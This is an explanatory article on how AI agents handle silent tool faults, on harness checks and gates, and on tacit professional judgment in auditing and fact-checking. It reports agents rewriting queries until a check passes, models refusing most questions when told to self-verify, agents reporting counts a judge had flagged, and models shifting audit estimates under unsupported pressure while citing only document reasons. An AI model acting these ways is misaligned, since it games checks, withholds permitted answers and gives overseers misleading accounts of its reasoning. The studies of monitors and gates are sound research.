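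The same test resolves the ambiguity in the library catalogue example. If a search returns the same count with and without the condition that books be in Portuguese, the service may be ignoring the condition, or every book may be in Portuguese, as in a Lisbon publisher's catalogue. A search for books that are *not* in Portuguese distinguishes the two, because it returns zero if every book is in Portuguese and 18,412 again if the service ignores the condition.

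Some services can't process "not". For those, SilentGuard can change a condition's value, for example from Portuguese to French, and treat an unchanged count as a sign that the service ignored the condition. It can also compare the field names in a request with the service's published list before sending it, which would have caught `lang`.

Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research services had at least one silent fault of this general kind. When a search condition was misnamed, ChEMBL, a database of molecules relevant to drug discovery, returned 2,921,148 records instead of the correct 4,225.

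### Evidence, permission and enforcement

To compare ways of acting on the invariant, Dip and colleagues wrote 36 questions about their count-only catalogue of invented records. They tested seven *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with six kinds of fault that recurred on every call.

| Method | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
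|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Checklist in the prompt | 72.3% | 16.2% | 84.1% |
| Reviewer model that examines each call before it runs | 73.8% | 15.8% | 80.4% |
| Permission to say "cannot be determined", with a general caution | 73.3% | 16.4% | 86.1% |
| Warning when the invariant fails | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| The same warning, with permission to say "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
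| SilentGuard, which withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

The learned warnings from *Outcome Monitors* did no better than the checklist, leaving 72.2% of answers wrong. Permission to abstain had almost no effect by itself but a large effect when combined with a warning based on the invariant. Even with both, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model, while no model exceeded 4% with SilentGuard.

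A separate experiment used another model as a judge. It varied whether the judge saw the results of the extra queries and whether the harness blocked the counts the judge rejected.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers when it only advised | Wrong answers when the harness blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's query and the reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Those and the results of the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

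The judge couldn't identify the right counts to block without the extra queries. With them, it flagged 82% of the faulty runs. But when it could only advise, agents still reported the flagged count in 77% of the runs it had flagged, so it also needed the ability to block.

SilentGuard enforces the check as follows:

1. The harness tests the invariant for every condition in the query.
2. If the test fails, it sends the agent's query once more and tests the new reply.
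3. If that fails too, it removes the count from the reply. It tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined.
4. If the agent still reports a count that has not passed, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

The harness also requires the accepted query to have at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Otherwise, the agent could obtain a verified count of 120 human samples and report it as the number of human *liver* samples.

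Hiding the failed number from the agent matters. In another version, the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. Agents often kept rewriting the query until it passed. The bookkeeping models in FinBalance had a similar problem, reporting fewer contradictions once feedback drew their attention to totals that had to match.

Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs without a check. A warning reduced this to 11% for Sol but left it at 54% for Terra and 63% for Luna. When the prompt told them to run the invariant test themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average. But their accuracy on runs without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most questions. With SilentGuard, at most 1.4% of any model's answers were wrong, and accuracy on runs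 without a fault was 98.1%.

Withholding turns a plausible wrong value into an obvious failure, which agents also handled better in Zhang and colleagues' e-commerce tests.

### Why instructions helped in one experiment but not the others

Yang and colleagues' instruction to seek other evidence reduced adoption of wrong results by about 4 to 10 points, depending on the tool. Dip and colleagues' checklist reduced wrong answers by less than 2 points, and the extra line in Kraishan's experiment did not improve detection. The most likely explanation is that the models in Yang and colleagues' experiment more often had some evidence against the wrong result.

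Without tools, Yang and colleagues' models answered about 55% of the search questions and 85% of the arithmetic problems correctly, so they could often compare a tool's result with their own answer. Dip and colleagues invented their records, so no model could know how many matched a query. An instruction that applies when a result "conflicts with relevant prior knowledge" would not apply in that case. Kraishan's agents could sometimes compare a value with an earlier one, but they could rarely know the value in advance.

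Yang and colleagues' detailed results partly support this explanation. The same instruction reduced adoption from 21.6% to 8.0% for addition, which models do well, and from 33.0% to 23.5% for claims about nineteenth-century novels. For papers published after the models' training, adoption stayed at about 58%. Adoption for well-known older papers fell only from 25.8% to 23.5%, which fits the explanation less well. The three studies also used different models and wording.

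A more specific instruction can tell the agent how to get evidence. The GPT-5.6 models gave far fewer wrong counts when the instruction specified which extra queries to send and how to compare the results. "Check whether this is right" didn't include a method. It was still difficult to get the models to answer when the test passed, and the harness could handle that step more reliably.

### The opposite mistake: ignoring a correct result

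*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) shows why it is risky to tell agents to trust their own knowledge over a tool. Soni wrote 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property that each required a tool. The tool returned a value that contradicted the one a model was likely to remember, and the correct response was to use the tool's value.

Yang and colleagues' search questions created the same conflict between what the model remembers and what the tool returns. The tool is wrong in one test and the memory is wrong in the other, so a general rule about which to prefer will fail one of the two tests. The agent needs further evidence, such as a second source or the date when each value was true.

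Grok-4.3, the best of 19 models, used the tool's value properly in 86.3% of Soni's questions. It failed to make a valid tool call in 11.8% and ignored the returned value in 1.7%. Two older Llama models ignored the value in 11.2% and 30.4% of questions, and every other model did so in 5.5% or less. Most models in this test were much more likely to skip a tool than to ignore its answer.

If developers encourage too much doubt, an agent could become less accurate when its search results are correct. When Yang and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to compare search results with its own knowledge, its accuracy when the results were correct fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Tests of such instructions therefore need to include working tools as well as broken ones.

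### What withholding costs

SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving no answer. With a fault present, 95.8% of its runs ended without a count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the withheld counts were correct. One of the six faults affected only queries containing "not", so the agent's original count could be correct even when the harness's extra queries broke the invariant.

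Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Dip and colleagues score each method as

score = correct answers − *λ* × wrong answers

where *λ* is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. SilentGuard scores better than no check when *λ* is greater than

(16.4 − 2.4) ÷ (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.19

So withholding answers is worthwhile here even if a wrong count does only a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. In another test, the agents had to list the matching records despite faults that SilentGuard's designers had not planned for. Withholding reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but also reduced correct ones from 56.7% to 7.1%. It was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong list did more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a correct one did good. A careful business might accept that trade-off for payments but not for a casual search.

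These figures cover only faulty runs. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of runs had a fault, agents without a check would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those wrong.

The invariant also misses faults that affect all the queries consistently. Suppose the service treats "liver" as any tissue whose name begins with "liver", including 12 samples labelled "liver tumour". It returns 42 for liver and 78 for not liver, which still add up to 120. On six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. A service that gives false but consistent answers to every query can pass almost every time, so detecting its errors requires a separate source.

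A working service can also fail the test. If five of the 120 human samples have no recorded tissue, a database may leave them out of both the "liver" and "not liver" counts, which then add up to 115. The developer would need a third query to count missing values before treating a mismatch as proof of a fault.

Automatic repair gives the user a number, but that number can be wrong. Dip and colleagues tried a version that recalculated the count in a different way. It recovered 57.3% of the right answers for the faults it was designed for, but on the new faults it returned 49 wrong repairs marked as verified.

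Agents can recover more safely when the harness returns an error that identifies what was wrong with the request. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong instructions for nine real research services, and 89.8% of the resulting answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from comparing field names with the published list, because the error message listed the allowed names. For the library catalogue, such a message would let the agent replace `lang` with `language` and find the 307 books.

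### Refusing an action before it happens

Agents can also make changes that are hard to undo. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested software that works like a bank's approver. Their agents handled simulated airline bookings using tools that would carry out any properly written request, even one that broke the airline's rules. In 78% of the observed failures, the final bookings were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

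The researchers added four gates that check a proposed change and the current booking before the tool runs. One gate blocks cancellations that aren't allowed because of the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken. Another blocks any change to the number of passengers. When a gate blocks a change, the booking stays as it was and the agent receives the reason.

The gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% on 50 tasks, each attempted five times. The share of tasks that succeeded on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task found almost the same gain in success rate. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment.

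In one task, the user gave the agent false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules prohibited. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, compared with at most one of 16 without them. The gate used the booking record, not what the user said.

The gates' accuracy depended heavily on the quality of their rules. In an audit of their decisions, all 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were correct, but 40 of the 42 refusals by the baggage gate blocked changes that the correct solution required. Developers should therefore audit each gate separately, because a gate with a wrong rule will reliably block good actions.

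Reddy and colleagues did not test whether wording the same rules more strongly in the prompt would have worked as well. Some of the gain may also have come from the reasons included with refusals, which showed the agent what to change. The gates enforced the rules in software, but agents still had to find an acceptable alternative after a refusal. In one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, and all five attempts failed.

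Gates add little when the tools already enforce the rules. On eight tasks with a simulated shop whose tools rejected prohibited changes, adding a gate lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A gate also needs a rule that a program can apply using the request and the stored records. A program can check whether a ticket is refundable, but it can't judge whether a bereaved passenger should get an exception.

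## Which parts of professional checking rest on unwritten judgment?

A person has to decide whether a bereaved airline passenger deserves an exception to the refund rules. This may be because the airline has never written a rule for such cases, or because its staff rely on *tacit judgment*, a skill that practitioners use reliably but cannot fully state as rules. A developer can get a missing rule by asking the staff, but asking may not work for tacit judgment.

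### What people know but cannot state

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how. People recognise a friend at a glance, but any description they could give would fit millions of others. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks but learn to recognise a disease by examining patients alongside a teacher.

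Polanyi argued that even when people manage to teach such skills, their instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by working out something the teacher could not say. He also accepted that researchers can discover some of what a skilled person does, for example by studying a cyclist's movements. His claim therefore leaves open whether someone else could write down what the practitioner can't.

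In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective. Relational knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort, according to Chicago Reference's summary of his 2010 book. Somatic knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle, and it matters little for checking documents. Collective knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life.

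*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example of relational knowledge from the early days of a type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from a circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy component on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its odd habit of mounting the component upside down above the laser, which kept a connecting wire short enough for the laser to work. Some of them probably did this without knowing why, and the explanation appeared in writing only later.

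Much of what an agent needs to know about its tools is probably relational, meaning that someone already knows it and could explain it but hasn't. For example, somebody who maintains the library catalogue knows that it ignores misnamed fields, and could tell the developer in one sentence.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Practitioners can also be confident and wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other experts who made good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree when they compared the two bodies of research in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but both concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had a chance to learn its regularities, which usually requires prompt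 feedback on earlier judgments. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus that expertise develops only under certain conditions.

Nurses in newborn intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the signs to train new nurses.

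A formula can also apply an expert's own method better than the expert does. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests. For each clinician, he calculated a formula that imitated the weight they gave to each of 11 test scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. Clinicians may judge the same scores differently at different times, which a formula never does.

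An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet the two conditions. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would become good officers. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Checkers differ a lot in how much feedback they get. An employee who approves a duplicate payment may hear from the supplier within days. An auditor who accepts an estimate that is too low may find out years later or never. Long experience with such estimates is therefore weaker evidence of skill.

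### What to doubt

The international auditing standard ISA 200 requires *professional scepticism*, which means keeping a questioning mind, watching for signs of error or fraud, and assessing evidence critically. The standard describes an attitude and leaves the auditor to decide which figures look suspicious. ISA 520, on *analytical procedures*, is closer to a set of steps. The auditor works out what a figure should be, decides how large a difference is acceptable, and investigates any larger difference by questioning management and getting evidence for its answers.

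*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested AI models on this procedure. In one case, a fictional manufacturer set aside $850,000 for customers' debts that it didn't expect to collect. Applying last year's rates to this year's figures gave an expected amount of $1.9 million to $2 million. The shortfall of about $1.1 million was well above the $300,000 threshold for investigation, so it needed an explanation.

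Ordinary software could do all of this arithmetic. It is harder to decide whether last year's rates still apply and whether management's explanation is convincing. The standards give some guidance on the second question, because they require evidence beyond management's word.

Wang gave six such cases to 12 model settings, each combining a model with a set amount of reasoning. The models saw only management's explanation in half the runs, and also saw a signed agreement, a schedule of later events and an approval memo in the other half. The table shows their average estimates on a scale where 0 is management's figure and 100 is the auditors' expectation.

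| Model setting | Explanation only | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 83 | 24 |

The models mostly followed the written rule, staying near the auditors' figure when management offered only an explanation. Given the same three documents, they differed widely on how far to change the estimate, which no rule specifies. Wang's cases have no correct estimate, so the results don't show which model weighed the documents best.

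People also apply written rules inconsistently. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which food-safety inspectors using the same written code disagreed 60% of the time about identical conditions. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. When two models disagree, two professionals might have disagreed too.

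Fact-checkers have to choose among far more claims than they can investigate. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes how Full Fact and other organisations use software to find checkable claims in news, politics and social media, then weigh several factors to decide which are worth checking. The claims they check are not a random sample, so the share that turn out to be false is a poor guide to public debate as a whole. Likewise, an agent that checks only suspicious results can't tell from its record how often the other results were wrong.

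### How much to check

Auditors look for *material* errors, which are important enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts, rather than for every error. In Wang's cases, the limit for the accounts as a whole was $1.5 million. The auditors worked to a lower limit of $1.1 million because small errors they missed could add up.

A program can compare an error with these limits, but somebody has to set them, and size is not the only consideration. A $50,000 error could be material if it turned a loss into a profit or concealed a bribe. Similarly, a developer can tell an agent to verify every refund above $100, but a $20 refund to the wrong person may still reveal private information.

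Auditors also have to decide how many items to examine. If a share *p* of all items is wrong, the probability that a random sample of *n* items contains no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

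*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

An auditor who checks 60 items and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. If one of the 60 items is wrong, that limit rises to about 7.7%. If the auditor checks 300 items and finds no errors, the limit is about 1%.

Suppose a harness picks 60 of an agent's 5,000 tool results at random, checks them against separate evidence and finds no errors. Up to about 250 of the 5,000 could still be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the agent used the results.

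The rule also assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker catches only 80% of them, the limit after 60 clean items is about 6%. A checker who sampled the library's records would notice the ignored language condition only if they looked at the language, so they would still have to decide what to doubt.

Intuition is a bad substitute for calculating a sample size. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which experienced statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition instead of the rules they knew. An agent's harness should therefore calculate the sample size, while people decide what error rate they can accept.

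Audit firms increasingly use software to examine every transaction instead of a sample. In AB Magazine's *Audit's not so secret agents*, KPMG's head of audit innovation describes this as the firm's approach and says professional judgment remains "central". Examining everything removes the risk that errors lie outside the sample, but it doesn't help with errors the test can't recognise, such as a genuine-looking invoice for work nobody did. Somebody also still has to decide which of the many unusual items to investigate.

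### When to stop

In a study that Collins and Thorne describe, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One recipient called it "professionally done", but the physicists still decided not to study it further.

Collins combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field to produce eight reasons. A program could check some of them, such as whether the author had published much before and whether the author and journal mostly cited themselves. But somebody would have to decide how much self-citation is too much, and Collins and Thorne admit that their own paper, which often cites Collins, might fail such a test. Other reasons would be harder to program, such as the unusual style the physicists noticed and their knowledge that their field had lost interest in attacks on relativity.

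They also knew they could be wrong, and one mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". An agent that stops after checking a publisher's reputation takes the same risk. How much risk is acceptable depends on what would happen if the agent were wrong.

A checker also has to judge whether anything important is missing. *One note in three* (2026) tested this on medical notes that AI systems wrote from conversations between doctors and patients. A first search listed possible errors in the notes, and a panel of models from two families tried to confirm them. The panel most often confirmed errors it could check against the text, such as a wrong dose. It confirmed only 78 of 1,284 possible omissions, or 6.1%. The first search may have wrongly flagged many omissions, or the panel may have rejected real ones. In both cases, the panel had to judge what a good note should contain, which it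 couldn't determine from the conversation alone.

### Whose opinion should change the answer?

In the second part of Wang's experiment, someone told the model, without giving any evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low and asked it to reconsider. The message came from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer. Wang analysed 9,050 replies, including some to a neutral request to confirm the estimate.

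The partner's unsupported opinion shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12 settings, and the colleague's and outside reviewer's opinions each did so in seven. The finance chief had much less influence. The GPT-6 settings, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never moved towards management's figure when the finance chief asked them to. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials, and the two Qwen settings in about a quarter.

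Some messages from the finance chief also hinted at a job with the client. The GPT-6 and Claude models called this a threat to their independence in almost every reply, and usually referred the matter to someone senior. The profession's code of ethics covers employment with a client, so this behaviour follows a written rule. A partner is allowed to comment on an auditor's work, but the models' instructions didn't explain how to treat a comment without reasons. Many of the models treated it as grounds for a new estimate.

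Human auditors can also give in to pressure. Wang cites an experiment by Lord and DeZoort in which pressure from a superior made auditors more willing to approve a seriously misstated balance, while pressure from colleagues had no significant effect. The human and AI experiments used different tasks, so they can't show which group gives in more easily.

When the GPT-6 models and Opus changed an estimate after someone objected, they almost always made it more cautious, while Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved in either direction. All the models usually justified the change with reasons from the case documents and seldom mentioned the person who had objected. Someone who read only the final explanation would think the model had reconsidered the evidence, so the harness should save the objection as well.

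Wang suggests telling models to treat an objection without evidence as a request for more evidence, but did not test this. General instructions achieved little in the experiments on wrong tool results, so a developer could also have the harness reject a changed estimate unless the agent cites a new document. This rule would not settle whom the agent should ask for one.

### What fact-checkers and auditors would hand to AI

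The fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine interviewed for *From Trust to Truth* (2025) wanted AI to support their decisions but not make them. They complained that existing tools handled easy cases well but failed on the hard ones, where fact-checkers needed help. The German media representatives wanted to be able to explain any AI-assisted conclusion to the public. Some fact-checkers were not allowed to put investigation material into any AI tool.

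They also feared that one misleading fact-check among thousands of correct ones could ruin their reputation. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a tool would have to complete about 3,000 checks without an error to show that it is wrong less than once in a thousand.

Newsroom managers can be more enthusiastic about AI than the fact-checkers, who would have to answer for its mistakes. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) includes interviews with the managers responsible for introducing AI at four Norwegian media organisations around the 2025 election. One of these organisations, the newspaper VG, told its journalists to run every new idea through an AI service before discussing it with a colleague. Its AI manager expected agents to search the web and suggest what to write about, which would give the agents part of the decision about what deserves attention.

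Audit firms similarly separate routine work from judgment. EY describes using AI to process and document samples, find unusual items and help allocate tasks, which leaves auditors more time for work that needs judgment. In Likoglu's interviews for a bachelor's thesis, auditors who used AI also reported a shift from routine tasks towards analysis and supervision, though a student project is limited evidence.

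*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a more detailed but untested division of work between a model and an auditor for deciding whether a company can stay in business. The model would extract evidence from loan agreements and forecasts, and use checked calculation tools to test whether the company could pay its debts. The auditor would judge whether management's assumptions were realistic and write the opinion, and the model would argue against that opinion.

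Practitioners' preferences don't show what AI can do. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports a survey by the software company Caseware in which 88% of auditors saw at least some risk that AI would undermine professional judgment, and 53% thought it could improve audits. Yamoah (2026) argues that experienced auditors may resist AI advice because it threatens their professional identity. That could explain part of the reluctance, but the fact-checkers would still worry about answering for mistakes even if a tool were very accurate.

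### Can a model learn what nobody wrote down?

In 2014 the economist David Autor coined the term *Polanyi's paradox* for the difficulty of automating tasks that people perform without knowing the rules. Machine learning may offer a way around this difficulty, because a programmer can supply examples of good work instead of rules. Language models learn from enormous numbers of examples, so they might acquire skills that no expert has explained.

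*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step method for responding to pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to write down how the experts thought. They then gave people who had never tutored mathematics one of the two sets of guidance, or none.

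| Guidance given to novices | Average score compared with experts, on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
| The method from interviews with experts | 0.43 lower |
| GPT-4o's guidance, written without the conversations | 0.48 lower |
| GPT-4o's guidance, written from the conversations | 0.09 higher |

The examples therefore contained something, mostly about manner, that the experts' own method had left out or underplayed. GPT-4o's guidance told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement. It did better than the experts' method because its replies scored higher for caring; the difference in usefulness was not significant. GPT-4o also scored the replies, although the main findings held up with other models.

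In Collins's terms, the missing knowledge was relational, because a model could write it down once it had seen enough examples. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that some tacit knowledge cannot be written as rules, however long the list. If so, a model might have the skill but be unable to write a checklist that teaches it to others.

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's judgment fits into stated criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, with a record of how people had judged them. In journalism, for example, they predicted which press releases news outlets would cover and which articles editors would put on the home page. They compared a model that used only programs and written criteria with one that also learned directly from the texts and outcomes.

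They scored each model by how often it ranked a text that people had chosen above one they hadn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The share of predictable judgment that the written criteria captured is

(score with written criteria − 0.5) ÷ (score of the fully trained model − 0.5)

For readers' votes on short stories, the scores were 0.665 and 0.792, which are 0.165 and 0.292 above 0.5. Written criteria therefore captured about 57% (0.165 ÷ 0.292). The share was generally at least 85% in journalism, law, mathematics and software. It was lower in academic peer review, at 64% for predicting prizes and 61% for predicting acceptance.

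These results partly support both sides. Training on examples captured patterns that a long search for written criteria had missed, but in journalism most of the predictable judgment could be written down. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense. Their journalism tasks also measured which stories people chose, not whether the facts were right, so we can't apply the 85% figure to fact-checking.

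Collins and Thorne argue that language models still lack an important source of expert judgment. Physicists learn which papers to ignore through years of training and conversation within a small group, while models learn mainly from what people have published. They accept that a model could pick up similar criteria from written sources, or even join a group's conversations, but argue that it would still lack the broader apprenticeship. Others disagree about what tacit knowledge requires. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes Budding's argument that a model can have it if its internal workings have the right kind of structure. For a developer, the more practical question is whether missing stakes, feedback or local history makes a model's judgments worse.

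Wang's results suggest that having nothing at stake can help. The hint of a job made no model more likely to change its estimate, whereas the rules for human auditors exist because a job offer might influence them. But a model also has no reputation to protect, and concern for their reputation is one reason the German and Ukrainian fact-checkers are so careful.

Developers can give a model feedback when someone has recorded which judgments turned out well. Cho and colleagues had experts' replies, and Spangher and colleagues had editors' and readers' choices. Audits provide much less feedback of this kind. An error that nobody discovers is recorded as a correct judgment, and a model trained on those records would learn to repeat it.

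*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) tested whether a model could find story ideas for a reporter, and found that local history was a problem. The model's ratings of newsworthiness were usually within one point of people's ratings, so it was useful for a first selection. It was less useful for deciding which ideas deserved the reporter's time, because it preferred technically novel but vague ideas to concrete projects that already affected people. Reporters on a regular beat need specific leads.

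That test involved one reporter and a model from 2025. Now that the researchers have noticed the preference for concrete projects, a developer could easily add it to the prompt. The reporter would still know things that the prompt left out, such as which companies had promised similar projects and never delivered them.
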